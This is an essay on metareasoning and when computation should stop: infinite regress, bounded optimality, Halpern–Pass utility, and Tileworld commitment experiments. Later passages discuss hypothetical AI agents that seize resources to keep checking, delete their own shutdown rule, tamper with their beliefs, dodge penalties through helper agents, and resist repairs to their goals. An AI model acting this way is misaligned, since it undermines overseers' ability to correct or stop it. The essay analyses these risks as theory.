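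A driver who wants to reach the airport quickly can spend 2 minutes analyzing traffic data and still arrive 3 minutes sooner on average than by leaving at once. If the driver first needs 1 minute to work out that the analysis is worthwhile, the saving falls to 2 minutes. If working that out takes 4 minutes, the driver arrives a minute later on average than by leaving at once, and could have foreseen this only by making another calculation.

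The regress is a more serious objection to metareasoning than the halting problem, because it would apply even if every program halted. But it isn't a reason to prefer agents that can change their goals, since those agents also have to decide how long to think about changing them.

### When adding levels never settles the matter

In 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that an intelligent act can't always require intelligent planning beforehand, because the planning would then require planning of its own. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress can be harmless. For example, two players can know the rules of a game, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows this, and so on forever. For decisions, Mongin calls a regress harmless if adding more levels eventually stops changing the recommendation.

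He then describes a regress that never settles, using a simplified version of a framework from Mongin and Walliser's *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (1988). Suppose a firm is deciding how many workers to hire, and 20 is best when wages are low and 10 when they are high.

1. The best rule at the first level is "hire 20 if wages are low and 10 if they are high".
2. The firm pays programmers to work out its rule, and Mongin assumes that a rule costs more if it can lead to more different decisions. When wages are low, "always hire 20" has the same result and costs less, so an optimizer at the second level chooses that rule. When wages are high, it chooses "always hire 10".
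3. The second-level optimizer is therefore following a rule that can lead to two different choices, so this rule also costs more than a constant one. An optimizer at the third level replaces it, and the same thing happens at every later level.

Mongin concludes that optimizing can be positively irrational in such circumstances. But if all constant rules cost the same, the firm in this example hires 20 workers at low wages and 10 at high wages on every level, and only the description of how it decides changes. The regress arises because responding to the wage is free at each level and its cost is counted only at the level above. If the firm counted that cost from the start, it could compare "ignore the wage" with "look up the wage and respond to it", and choose once.

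Mongin also considers the reply that people reason through only a few levels. He points out that infinitely many levels could fit into a finite time if each took much less time than the one before. A physical computer can't keep speeding up like this, so a real agent has to stop at some level. For the philosopher Hanti Lin (2014), the remaining problem is to explain why it is rational to stop there.

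### Lipman's fixed point

The statistician Leonard Savage wondered in 1967 whether decision theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that there is no paradox. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a payment that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime, so it also has the option of testing the number first. It may be unsure how long the available tests take, so it could also investigate the tests before using them, and so on.

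Lipman looked for a set of options that is complete, in the sense that it already contains every way the agent could reduce its uncertainty about the options in the set. If U(O) is the agent's uncertainty about the options in O, and D(U(O)) is the set of all actions and procedures available to an agent with that uncertainty, a complete set satisfies

O = D(U(O))

Adding one level after another usually doesn't produce such a set, even after infinitely many levels. For example, a procedure that draws on computations from every level doesn't belong to any single one. Lipman therefore kept adding levels beyond the first infinite sequence, and proved that eventually nothing new appears. The agent then takes whichever option looks best to it. It has no further question about how to choose, because every way of investigating that question is already one of its options.

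This shows that a theorist can consistently describe an agent with limited reasoning as choosing the best way to decide, but it doesn't show how the agent finds that way. The theorist constructs the levels, and the agent doesn't work through them. Lipman assumes that the agent picks the option that looks best to it, though its view of the options can be completely wrong.

The model also includes procedures that compute forever. Lipman defends including them because, given the halting problem, we shouldn't assume the agent knows which procedures halt. An agent in the model could therefore choose an endless procedure because it looked best. The results still hold if every procedure must stop within a fixed number of steps, so a designer could impose this limit without bringing back the regress.

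### When no algorithm can find the best plan

Even without a regress, finding the best plan may be impossible. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that a basic problem in probabilistic planning is undecidable. An agent has a finite list of actions with random effects and can't observe the results. It must determine whether some sequence of actions, of any length, would reach a goal with a probability above a given threshold. The agent can calculate the probability of success for longer and longer sequences, and will eventually find a good enough one if it exists. If none exists, this search never ends, and no other method gives the right answer in every case.

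They proved similar results for agents that collect rewards forever with incomplete information about their surroundings, including agents that discount later rewards. An agent that discounts can still find a nearly optimal plan, however. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and each reward counts for 10% less than it would have one step earlier. Everything after the first 66 steps is then worth less than 0.01 in total. With finitely many possible actions and observations, there are finitely many plans for those 66 steps, so the agent can in principle compare them all and get within 0.01 of the best possible value, although this may take far too long in practice. Without discounting, even approximating the best value can be undecidable.

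### Choosing a program instead of a thought

No agent can be at fault for failing to do what no program on its computer could do. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), therefore compared whole programs rather than single actions or computations. For a machine M and an environment E, they define the best program as

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

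V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when machine M runs program l in environment E. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, V is the average utility across the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program has the highest value.

This definition has no higher level. If a program spends two seconds deciding whether to think, those two seconds pass in the environment too, and V already includes their effect. Metareasoning is one of the things a program may do, and the best program might not do any.

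If a machine can hold only finitely many programs, at least one of them must be best, because a finite set of expected scores has a highest value. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess computer playing under tournament rules with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2²⁶ bits. It can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Programs that never halt have scores too, since one that thinks forever about its first move runs out of time and loses.

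If the list of programs were infinite, there might be no best one. For example, if program n had an expected utility of 1 − 1/n, every program would be slightly worse than the next.

### Sorting the mail

Russell and Subramanian showed how to find the best program for a machine that reads postcodes on letters. When the next letter arrives, which happens at an unpredictable time, the machine must send the current letter to a bin or reject it. The machine has several neural networks for reading postcodes, and the slower ones are more accurate.

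Suppose the machine has two networks. One takes 2 seconds and is right 60% of the time, while the other takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first 10 seconds. If the machine runs only the fast network, it has an answer ready 80% of the time and sorts 48% of letters correctly. If it runs only the slow network, it sorts 36% correctly. If it runs the fast network and then the slow one, it has the fast answer if the next letter arrives between 2 and 8 seconds, and the slow answer after that. It then sorts 54% correctly (0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 90%).

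In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, the best sequence chosen from 40 networks performed about 7% better than the best single network at six letters a minute on the same hardware. The sorter never has to calculate the value of running another network, because its designers made that calculation once, when they chose the sequence.

For more complicated agents, the best program may be too hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every level of environmental complexity n above n₀,

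V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

V* is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity n, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. For example, a program meets the standard with k = 3 if its worst-case value on a machine three times as fast is at least as high as that of any other program on the original machine.

Russell and Subramanian used the doubling schedule for contract algorithms to build a mail sorter that meets this standard whatever the arrival times. On a machine four times as fast, it was quicker and more accurate than sequences tailored to each arrival rate. To stop at the right time, such a universal program still needs either a signal that time is up or a target for the quality of its answer. The right target depends on how much utility falls with time.

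### Who finds the program?

Bounded optimality ends the regress for the agent by making its designer work out how long it should think. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that optimization in practice often involves "passing the buck", which means finding something that can search for a solution instead of finding the solution ourselves. Bounded optimality reverses this by returning the search to the designer. Godara and Alemán (2024) write in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning* that discussions of metareasoning usually describe the best way to think but neglect the process that finds it, which could be evolution, development or the agent's own reasoning.

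Moving the work to the designer helps when one design serves many decisions. A sorter handling six letters a minute processes about 3 million letters a year, so an hour spent choosing its sequence adds about a millisecond per letter over that year. But a designer can't test all 2^(2^26) chess programs, so has to decide when to stop looking for a better one.

The agent may also never find out that its program is the best. Suppose an agent must immediately answer whether a certain program ever halts, and it scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The best program for the agent is either "say yes" or "say no", but the designer may not be able to tell which. An agent with the right one would be bounded-optimal by luck. Luck matters less when scores are averaged over many environments, because an agent that always says yes will often be wrong.

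Designers can sometimes guarantee that a program is close to the best without identifying the best one. Russell and Subramanian consider a system that learns its decision rules and their quality from experience. If each rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each quality estimate is within δ of the true value, the program built from them falls short of the best by at most ε + 2δ, or 0.02 when ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005. The learning method achieves that accuracy with high probability.

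Bounded optimality is a standard for judging programs but doesn't provide a method for finding the best one. It does answer the objection that a rational agent must complete an endless series of calculations before it acts.

### Making the last calculation cheap

A designer can also end the regress with a calculation so cheap that deciding whether to perform it isn't worth the trouble. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, split an agent's total time into three parts:

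t = tₑ + tₘ + tₘₘ

Here tₑ is the time spent solving the problem, tₘ is the time spent planning how to solve it, and tₘₘ is the small, constant time spent calculating the best values of tₑ and tₘ.

The first case is an agent that does no planning and only chooses how long to work. After tₑ seconds, its answer has utility 1 − e^(−ktₑ), where k sets how quickly the answer improves, and each second of delay reduces utility by c. The best working time is ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the agent should work for 9.16 seconds, for a net utility of 0.23. If c doubles to 0.08, it should work for 2.23 seconds, for a net utility of 0.02.

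Using the formula in the first case lowers the agent's utility by 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004. If the model is accurate, a further level of reasoning could save at most that much, so the agent has a good reason to stop there. The formula isn't worth using when c is 0.099, because the best working time is then only a tenth of a second and the work gains less utility than using the formula loses. Even so, an agent that uses it ends up less than 0.001 worse off than if it had acted at once.

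Planning is worthwhile when it saves more time than it takes. Suppose an agent using the same kind of method needs an answer worth 0.9. With k = 0.1 and no planning, this takes 23 seconds. If each second of planning raises k by 0.05, the agent finishes soonest by planning for 4.8 seconds and then working for 6.8, about 11.6 seconds in total. If each second of planning raised k by only 0.004, any planning would make the total longer.

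To use these formulas, the agent must know k, c and the effect of planning. It would have to learn them from earlier problems or get them from its designer.

### How hard is optimal metareasoning?

In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015), Lin, Kolobov and colleagues studied an agent that can either think or act at every step. They treated the choice between thinking and acting as a planning problem of its own, in which each state combines the state of the world with the internal state of the agent's planning program. They proved that solving this problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the original planning program to completion. The proof assumes that the planning program always halts.

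In practice, optimal metareasoning can defeat its own purpose. The construction in the proof has to run the planning program to completion to find out what further thinking would achieve, and by then the agent has already solved the original problem. The agent would also have to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, and deciding how to divide it leads back to the regress.

Lin and colleagues therefore used an approximation. At each step, their method estimates the value of a little more thinking from how much the last round improved its estimates, and assumes that the agent won't think again afterward. They tested it on a simulated agent crossing a windy 100 × 100 grid. They compared the expected cost of the agent's crude starting plan with that of the best plan, excluding the cost of finding it:

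| Setting | Starting plan | Best plan | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable winds, varying cost of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 |
| Changeable winds, varying cost of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 |
| Starting square where thinking and acting are very expensive | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks, few ways to recover | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 |
| Wind moves the agent while it thinks, more ways to recover | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 |

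When the winds were changeable, their method beat simpler rules at every penalty for thinking they tried, even when they tuned those rules to the situation. These rules included thinking for a fixed number of steps before acting and thinking with a fixed probability at each step. An agent using their method quickly left the starting square, where the penalty for thinking was high, and did most of its thinking elsewhere.

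The method gained little when the wind moved the agent and recovery was difficult. In that setting, thinking for one to three steps at the start and never again was nearly optimal. The agent sometimes paused to think, drifted to an unfamiliar square, paused again because the method had no record of progress there, and drifted further. The method did much better when the agent had more ways to recover.

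Estimating the value of several future rounds of thinking worked poorly because the prediction errors accumulated. So an agent with unreliable predictions may do better to look only one step ahead, even though this can make an ideal agent stop thinking too early.

### Putting computation into the utility function

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) gives an example in which an agent is asked whether a number is prime. The agent wins $1,000 if it is right, loses $1,000 if it is wrong, and receives $1 if it passes. If it thinks both answers are equally likely, guessing is worth nothing on average, so passing is better. Testing the number is better still if the test is reliable and costs less than $999.

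In their general theory, the agent chooses a program rather than an action. The agent's utility depends on the state of the world, the program's output and the program's complexity, which might be its running time or memory use. The agent can be uncertain, or even mistaken, about how long a program will run and whether its output will be right.

The theory can also measure the value of information that makes a computation easier. Suppose a secret worth $1,000,000 is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try 2²⁰ combinations. Its chance of success is about one in a million, so trying is worth about $0.95. If it learned the first 20 digits, it could try every remaining combination and be certain to open the safe. Ordinary decision theory gives those digits no value, because they reveal nothing about the secret.

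Halpern and Pass assume that the agent already has a probability for statements such as "this program will halt in 10,000 steps". They acknowledge that calculating such probabilities also takes computation, and *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) repeats this point for games with several players. Their theory describes what an agent should choose given its beliefs, so it doesn't end the regress for an agent that has to calculate those beliefs first.

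### Does the utility function change?

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) distinguishes between penalizing an agent's computation and limiting it. A limit removes some programs from the agent's options without changing its utility function, whereas a penalty is part of that function. If delay already harms something the agent values, the penalty only makes that harm explicit. But if a designer adds a computation penalty to an agent that cared only about learning whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, the agent gets a different utility function. The designer can make this change before the agent starts running, and the function can then stay fixed.

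In Lipman's construction, each new level assigns utilities to new ways of deciding and must leave the utilities of all earlier options unchanged. Horvitz and Breese's agent uses the same utility function to choose how long to plan and how long to work. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, which need not represent it. They expect that a learning agent with too little memory to hold a program that stays best will have to rewrite itself as its program becomes obsolete. The same utility function still determines whether the new program is better than the old one.

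## When would an agent with a fixed utility function really compute forever?

The proof that an agent's best policy eventually stops assumes that computing itself lowers utility, that the agent can stop at any time, and that utility has an upper limit. When one of these assumptions fails, an agent with a fixed utility function can compute forever. Sometimes this is exactly what the agent values, but in other cases it never stops even though stopping at almost any time would give it more utility.

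### Nothing to lose by continuing

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could test repeatedly whether they meet the specifications. Each test is worth less than the one before. But if testing has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility, it will keep testing and gathering resources for more tests.

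Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of the clips is faulty. Each test has a 50% chance of finding the fault if there is one, and the agent repairs any fault it finds. The first test raises the probability of 32 good paperclips by 0.5 percentage points and the second by 0.25. The thirtieth still raises it, by about one in 100 billion. If each test lowered the agent's utility by a millionth, the agent would stop after 13 fault-free tests. If each test lowered it by a billionth, the agent would stop after 23.

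The agent is rational to keep testing, because its utility function rewards only having 32 good paperclips and each test makes that slightly more likely. The same goes for the agent that cares only about learning whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. This can happen even when the task is decidable, as counting to 32 is. A participant in *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, an online discussion of Bostrom's example, pointed out that a machine told to calculate pi to ten decimal places could also use up everything within reach to check its answer.

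Testing uses electricity, but this agent values electricity only as a means of running more tests. A physical effect of testing lowers the agent's utility only if it changes something the agent cares about. If each test has a one-in-a-million chance of bending a clip in a way that no later test will reveal, the agent will stop after 13 tests, even if its designer gave it no reason to save time or power.

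### A machine for the Riemann hypothesis

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits Marvin Minsky with a related example. An AI program designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Like Bostrom's agent, it has one goal and loses nothing it values by using more resources.

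Levent Alpöge's 17-million-line Lean proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the proof's release, explains how volunteers checked it. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

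The communities declared full confidence after about a day of checking. Minsky's machine could stop at the same point if its utility function counted a checked proof as success. If the function instead required the highest possible probability of being right, the machine would behave like Bostrom's agent and keep building checkers.

If the problem were undecidable, the machine would not even have a proof as an end point. A machine that searches for a proof or refutation of the continuum hypothesis from the standard axioms will never find either if those axioms are consistent. A machine told to determine, for every program, whether it halts would make progress, but infinitely many programs would always remain unclassified. Another supercomputer would always look useful to it, so it would never give its computers back, whereas Minsky's machine might have done so after November 2026.

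### Stopping only with a proof

Some agents are allowed to stop only when they have proved their answer right. Tuisov calls this exact or certificate-seeking search. A history of computations is "certifying" if some decision has zero loss in every situation consistent with the results so far. In route planning, for example, if the best route found so far is 12 km long and every unfinished route must come to at least 12 km, the program has proved that no route is shorter and may stop.

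Let V(H) be the lowest expected cost of reaching a certificate after history H. It is zero if H is certifying. Otherwise

V(H) = min over c of [τ(c, H) + E V(H, c, Y)]

τ(c, H) measures the resources computation c uses and Y is its result, as in Tuisov's formula for computation that uses resources, but this formula doesn't include the option of stopping now.

Suppose every computation costs at least 1 and no certificate exists. V(H) must then be at least 1 more than the lowest value of V that could follow, which must itself be at least 1 more than the next, and so on. No finite number is large enough, so the expected cost is infinite. (Tuisov requires only that each cost be positive. If each computation cost half as much as the one before, the total would be finite, although the search would still never end.)

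If a search stops only when it finds a certificate, even a small chance that no certificate exists makes its expected running time infinite. If that chance is one in a billion, the expected running time is infinite both for a search that would probably finish in a second and for one that would probably take a century. An agent that compared them only by expected running time would have no reason to prefer the faster one.

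This rule is safe on a finite road map, where a certificate always exists. On questions that may have no proof, an agent following the rule may never stop, because the rule doesn't allow it to give up. The designer can allow this by imposing a finite penalty for stopping without proof. The agent then faces an ordinary search for a prize equal to the penalty, like the proof search that a machine should abandon after 139 units of time.

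### One goal above everything else

As that penalty grows, the agent searches for longer before it gives up, but no finite penalty makes it search forever. The agent does search forever if the search has absolute priority. Clark's 1999 machine ranked its investigation above everything else, so no gain elsewhere could make up for a lower chance of success.

Suppose a search has a 1/4 chance of succeeding in its first hour. If that fails, the second hour has a 1/9 chance, the third 1/16, and so on. The search has a 50% chance of ever succeeding. Suppose also that an agent has a limited number of working hours and values success a billion times as much as an hour of other work. It should turn to other work when an hour's chance of success falls below one in a billion, which happens after about 31,600 hours, or 3.6 years. An agent that gives the search absolute priority will never turn to other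 work, because the chance never reaches zero.

An agent that gives success absolute priority can't be described by an ordinary utility function, which represents preferences by single numbers. Such a function requires that for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad one is exactly as attractive as the middling one. For example, the good outcome could be success, the middling one a productive year of other work, and the bad one a wasted year. The agent prefers any gamble with some chance of success to the productive year, and prefers the productive year to a gamble with no chance of success, so no gamble is exactly as attractive as the productive year. The agent's designer would have to give each outcome two numbers and have the agent use the second only to break ties in the first.

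An agent that values only success, like the Goldbach agent, does have an ordinary utility function, and it also searches forever. Both agents are consistent, and they keep searching because of what they value. If this is what Clark means by an unalterable top goal, his complaint is correct.

### No best time to stop

In *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983), the philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that gets better every day. Whichever day the owner chooses to drink it, the next day would be better. An owner who always waits for a better day never drinks the wine, which is the worst plan available.

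An agent running an anytime algorithm is in the same position if the answer keeps improving and it loses nothing by waiting. Suppose the answer is worth 1 − 1/n after n days, but only if the agent stops and uses it. Stopping a day later is always better, but never stopping is worth 0. This case violates the assumption that a best policy exists. Unlike the Goldbach agent, an agent that waits forever here fails by its own standard, because stopping on any day after the first would have been better.

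Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne show in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004) how sensible decisions can together produce this failure. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, so that she finishes all her choices in a finite time. She enjoys each slice and faces no penalty for taking finitely many. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden, which matters more to her than any amount of apple.

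One more slice can't change a finite number of slices into an infinite one, whatever Eve does about the others. So she is better off taking each slice, considered by itself, but if she takes them all, she is expelled. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve should, if she can, bind herself to a plan to stop after some large finite number of slices. If she can't, that inability may get her expelled even though she never makes an irrational choice.

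Russell and Subramanian's approach of comparing whole programs provides this kind of commitment. If the wine's owner must hand the decision to a program of at most n bits, there are finitely many programs to choose from, so of those that ever open the bottle, one waits longest. But no general method can find it, for the same reason that none can solve the busy beaver problem of finding the longest running time among halting programs of a given length.

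### Always planning to stop later

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) describes an agent that is certain it will act but never does. The agent's goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. At each step, it may leave the button alone if it can prove that the button will be pressed later. Because it trusts its future reasoning, it concludes that its future self will either press the button or have a valid proof that someone will press it later still. Either way, the button gets pressed, so the agent doesn't need to press it now. It repeats this argument at every step, and nobody ever presses the button.

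The agent falsely believes that the task will be done at a later step. Each proof depends on the next, and the chain never reaches a step at which the agent acts. By Löb's theorem, a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. The paradox shows what could go wrong if a designer found a way around this limit. A deadline solves the problem because the agent can't pass the task on at the last step.

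Marcus Hutter met a similar difficulty when deciding how far ahead AIXI, his theoretical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent, should plan. In one of his examples, k days of uninterrupted work earn k² days of holiday. An agent that will live for 10,100 days and wants as much holiday as possible should work for 100 days and take the other 10,000 off. The longer the agent will live, the longer it should work first, and as its lifetime approaches infinity, so does its working time, so it never takes the holiday.

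Planning a fixed distance ahead can also lead to endless delay. Suppose an agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth n points on day n. Each morning, the agent makes the plan that earns the most points over ten days, counting today. On day 1 it plans to claim the prize on day 10. On day 2 it plans to claim it on day 11, and so on, so it never claims the prize.

This agent doesn't have a fixed utility function. On day 1, it places no value on claiming the prize on day 11, but on day 2 it ranks that outcome above every other. If it had kept its day-1 utility function, it would have claimed the prize on day 10. It is trapped because its values keep changing, which is the opposite of Clark's diagnosis.

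### When expected utility is infinite

If utility has no upper limit, an agent may be unable to compare stopping with continuing. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, Peter de Blanc (2009) considers an agent that gives every environment a computer program could produce a positive probability, with a computable lower limit on each probability. The agent's utility depends on what it perceives, and for any number, a program can find a series of perceptions that guarantees at least that much utility. Every policy then has infinite or undefined expected utility.

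The proof uses the busy beaver idea:

1. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before halting. For any computable function, B(n) is larger for infinitely many values of n.
2. For each program that halts, construct an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far, then gives it perceptions worth at least the number the program outputs.
3. The probabilities of these environments can't shrink faster than a certain computable rate, but their utilities grow like B(n). So infinitely many of them have a probability multiplied by utility of at least 1.
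4. Expected utility is the sum of these products over all environments, so it can't settle at a finite value.

No evidence the agent has collected rules out the environments in step 2. If utility is also unbounded below, other environments contribute infinitely many large negative terms.

This result removes the agent's basis for choosing between continuing to compute and stopping. An agent that computed the sum and waited for it to converge before acting would compute forever. De Blanc questions the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions, since people care about their families and not just about how their families appear to them.

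Unbounded utility can also cause trouble even when every expected value is finite. Suppose an agent has an answer worth 1, and each extra round of computing has a 50% chance of tripling the answer's value and a 50% chance of making it worthless. One more round always raises the expected value by half. But if the agent always continues, its chance of still having a usable answer after 20 rounds is about one in a million, and in the long run it is certain to end up with nothing.

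### Which remedies work?

An agent will stop the paperclip tests and the Goldbach search if each further step of computing makes it give up some utility, and that amount doesn't shrink toward zero. This happens when the agent has other valuable uses for its time. The research machine that earns a point for every settled question has such uses, while Bostrom's agent has none once it has made its paperclips. If the agent gives up only a little utility per step, this may rule out very little computing. Bostrom argues that once an agent can build self-copying space probes, it gives up so little to get extra resources that it may keep expanding for very small benefits.

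Unlimited improvement can outweigh a penalty for waiting. If the wine gains 1 unit of value a day and waiting subtracts 0.5, its owner still has no best day to drink it. By contrast, if an answer is worth 1 − 1/n after n days, a penalty of just 0.0001 a day makes day 100 the best time to stop.

Discounting later benefits can also make the agent stop waiting. If the wine is worth n on day n but each day's delay reduces the value of drinking it by 10%, days 9 and 10 tie for best. A 10% chance each day that the bottle breaks gives the same result even if the agent is patient, which is why Pollock had to make both the owner and the wine last forever. But if the wine doubled in value every day, neither discounting nor breakage at this rate would be enough to make the agent stop waiting.

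Discounting doesn't make the Goldbach agent stop. At 1% a day, an answer found after 1,000 days is worth about 0.00004 of what it would be worth today, but that is still more than stopping, which is worth 0. Bostrom shows that discounting doesn't make an agent stop gathering resources either. The benefits of a probe sent out in 100 million years count for almost nothing today, but so does the value of the resources needed to send it. Sending it is still worthwhile if the benefits will exceed the value of those resources at that time.

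An upper limit on utility makes de Blanc's sum converge and ends the gamble on tripling. With a limit of 1,000, the agent should stop after six successes, when its answer is worth 729, because another round would be worth at most 500 on average. But the utilities of the paperclip agent and the Goldbach agent already lie between 0 and 1, so a limit doesn't help them.

An agent can also accept a result that is nearly the best possible. If an answer is worth 1 − 1/n on day n, the agent could stop on day 1,000, when waiting longer would add at most 0.001. In the search with chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the agent could quit after 998 failed hours, or about six weeks, when the probability of ever succeeding has fallen to one in a thousand. This doesn't work for the wine that keeps gaining 1 unit a day, because there is no limit to how much more its owner could gain by waiting. It would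 work if the owner's utility had an upper limit.

### Where should the stopping rule go?

A nearly-best rule can be part of the agent's program without being part of its utility function. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* includes a discussion of such a rule for the paperclip agent, which would shut down when the probability that it had succeeded passed some threshold p. One worry was that the agent would never be certain that its probability had passed p, so it would start checking that instead. The reply was that the program will shut the agent down once the probability passes p, even if the agent doesn't know that it has.

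A more serious objection is that an agent able to rewrite itself might delete the rule, because shutting down at 99.9% is a mistake if its utility function still rewards a higher probability of 32 good paperclips. If the threshold were part of the utility function instead, the agent would value its own confidence, and tampering with its beliefs might be an easier way to raise that than checking the paperclips. Another participant preferred to penalize the agent for using resources, including any used by other agents on its behalf. If the penalty didn't cover other agents, the agent could avoid it by building a helper to do its checking.

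A penalty of this kind gives the agent a reason to stop. If nothing in the environment gives it one, the designer has to write one into the utility function. This supports much of Clark's original warning. A machine told to find an answer however much computation it takes may never stop, and general intelligence won't prevent this, because the machine isn't making an error.

The concession doesn't extend to Clark's later view that the utility function must be able to change. Before the machine starts, the designer can include the cost, the limit on utility or the finite penalty for giving up, and then leave the function fixed. But if the designer forgets, adding one of these later may be difficult. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. The Goldbach agent would therefore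 have a reason to resist a repair that made it willing to quit. This difficulty is a reason to let designers correct a utility function, but it doesn't show that an agent should replace its own when it gets bored.

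## Is giving up on a problem a change of goals?

Someone who puts down an unfinished crossword has stopped working on it but may still want to know the answers. Clark argues that boredom evolved to protect us from endless loops, and that it shows a sane mind needs goals it can change. The second claim follows only if boredom changes what a person wants. If it just leads people to a better way of getting what they already want, an agent with a fixed utility function could have it too.

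### Three things an agent can revise

The research machine that earns a point for every mathematical question it settles before 2100 could revise any of the following:

| What it revises | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Its current computation | It stops checking cases one by one and looks for a proof | The plan to settle question A, and the points rule |
| Its intention | It drops question A and takes up question B | The points rule |
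| Its utility function | It starts awarding points for winning at chess | Neither the plan nor the points rule |

An agent can return to an intention it has dropped. If someone publishes a result that makes question A easy, the machine has a reason to go back to A, because settling it still earns a point. The machine would have no such reason if its goals had changed so that it cared only about chess.

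Psychologists often use "goal" for what the table calls an intention. *On the Function of Boredom*, for example, describes boredom as an emotional signal to pursue an alternative goal when the current one no longer evokes much feeling. The machine changes goals in this sense when it switches from A to B.

Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical. This person might reconsider because a favorite artist announces a concert closer to home, because the theater postpones the show, or because they no longer enjoy musicals. Only the last reason is a change in what the person likes. Someone who saw only a canceled hotel booking couldn't tell which reason led to it.

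### Why a limited agent makes plans

An agent that kept reweighing all its options would get little done, because the world changes while it thinks. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) therefore gave their agent intentions as well as beliefs and desires. An intention settles a question for the time being. Once the agent has decided to attend a meeting, it can think about how to get there and ignore options that would make it miss the meeting.

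The agent handles new options as follows:

1. A quick check compares each new option with the agent's existing plans.
2. If the option fits those plans, the agent weighs it using its beliefs and desires.
3. If the option conflicts with them, the agent normally ignores it. But a "filter override" lets the option through if it meets certain conditions, such as offering a much cheaper way to do the same job.
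4. The agent then decides whether to keep its old intention or adopt the new option.

Bratman and colleagues give the example of a repair robot called Rosie, which goes to replace the picture tube in a broken display and finds that the contrast is turned off. This triggers the override, so Rosie drops its plan and turns up the contrast. In another version, Rosie finds that it could repair the old tube. It works out that a repair would be slightly better than a replacement, but the comparison takes so long that Rosie should have just replaced the tube. With a more sensitive override, an agent wastes more time on such comparisons but misses fewer good opportunities. They suggest that an agent might adjust the override if it noticed too much fruitless deliberation or too many missed opportunities.

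An agent can give up a plan as unworkable and still have the desire behind it. It may then make a new plan when an opportunity arises.

Whether an agent abandons an endless search can depend on what triggers reconsideration. In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque described a "fanatical" commitment, which an agent keeps until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. An agent with this kind of commitment to finding an exception to Goldbach's conjecture might search forever, because it might never have grounds for either belief. An override that also responds to lack of progress would let the agent reconsider, but its desires would be the same. If it wanted only one thing and knew only one way to get it, it would choose the same search again.

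### The Tileworld experiments

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by filling them. As Cariani describes the design, "cautious" agents reconsidered at every clock tick, "bold" agents finished their current plan first, and others reconsidered after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

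A simple calculation shows why this happens and why the result should also depend on how long each decision takes. Suppose there is always a hole ten steps away, each step takes a second, and holes disappear at a constant rate. A bold agent decides once and walks all the way, while a cautious agent decides again before every step and picks a new hole as soon as its target disappears.

| Time per decision | Average life of a hole | Holes filled per minute, bold | Holes filled per minute, cautious |
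|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 1 second | 5 seconds | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The cautious agent wins in the fast-changing world when decisions are quick, but it loses in both worlds when each decision takes a second, because it then spends half its time deciding.

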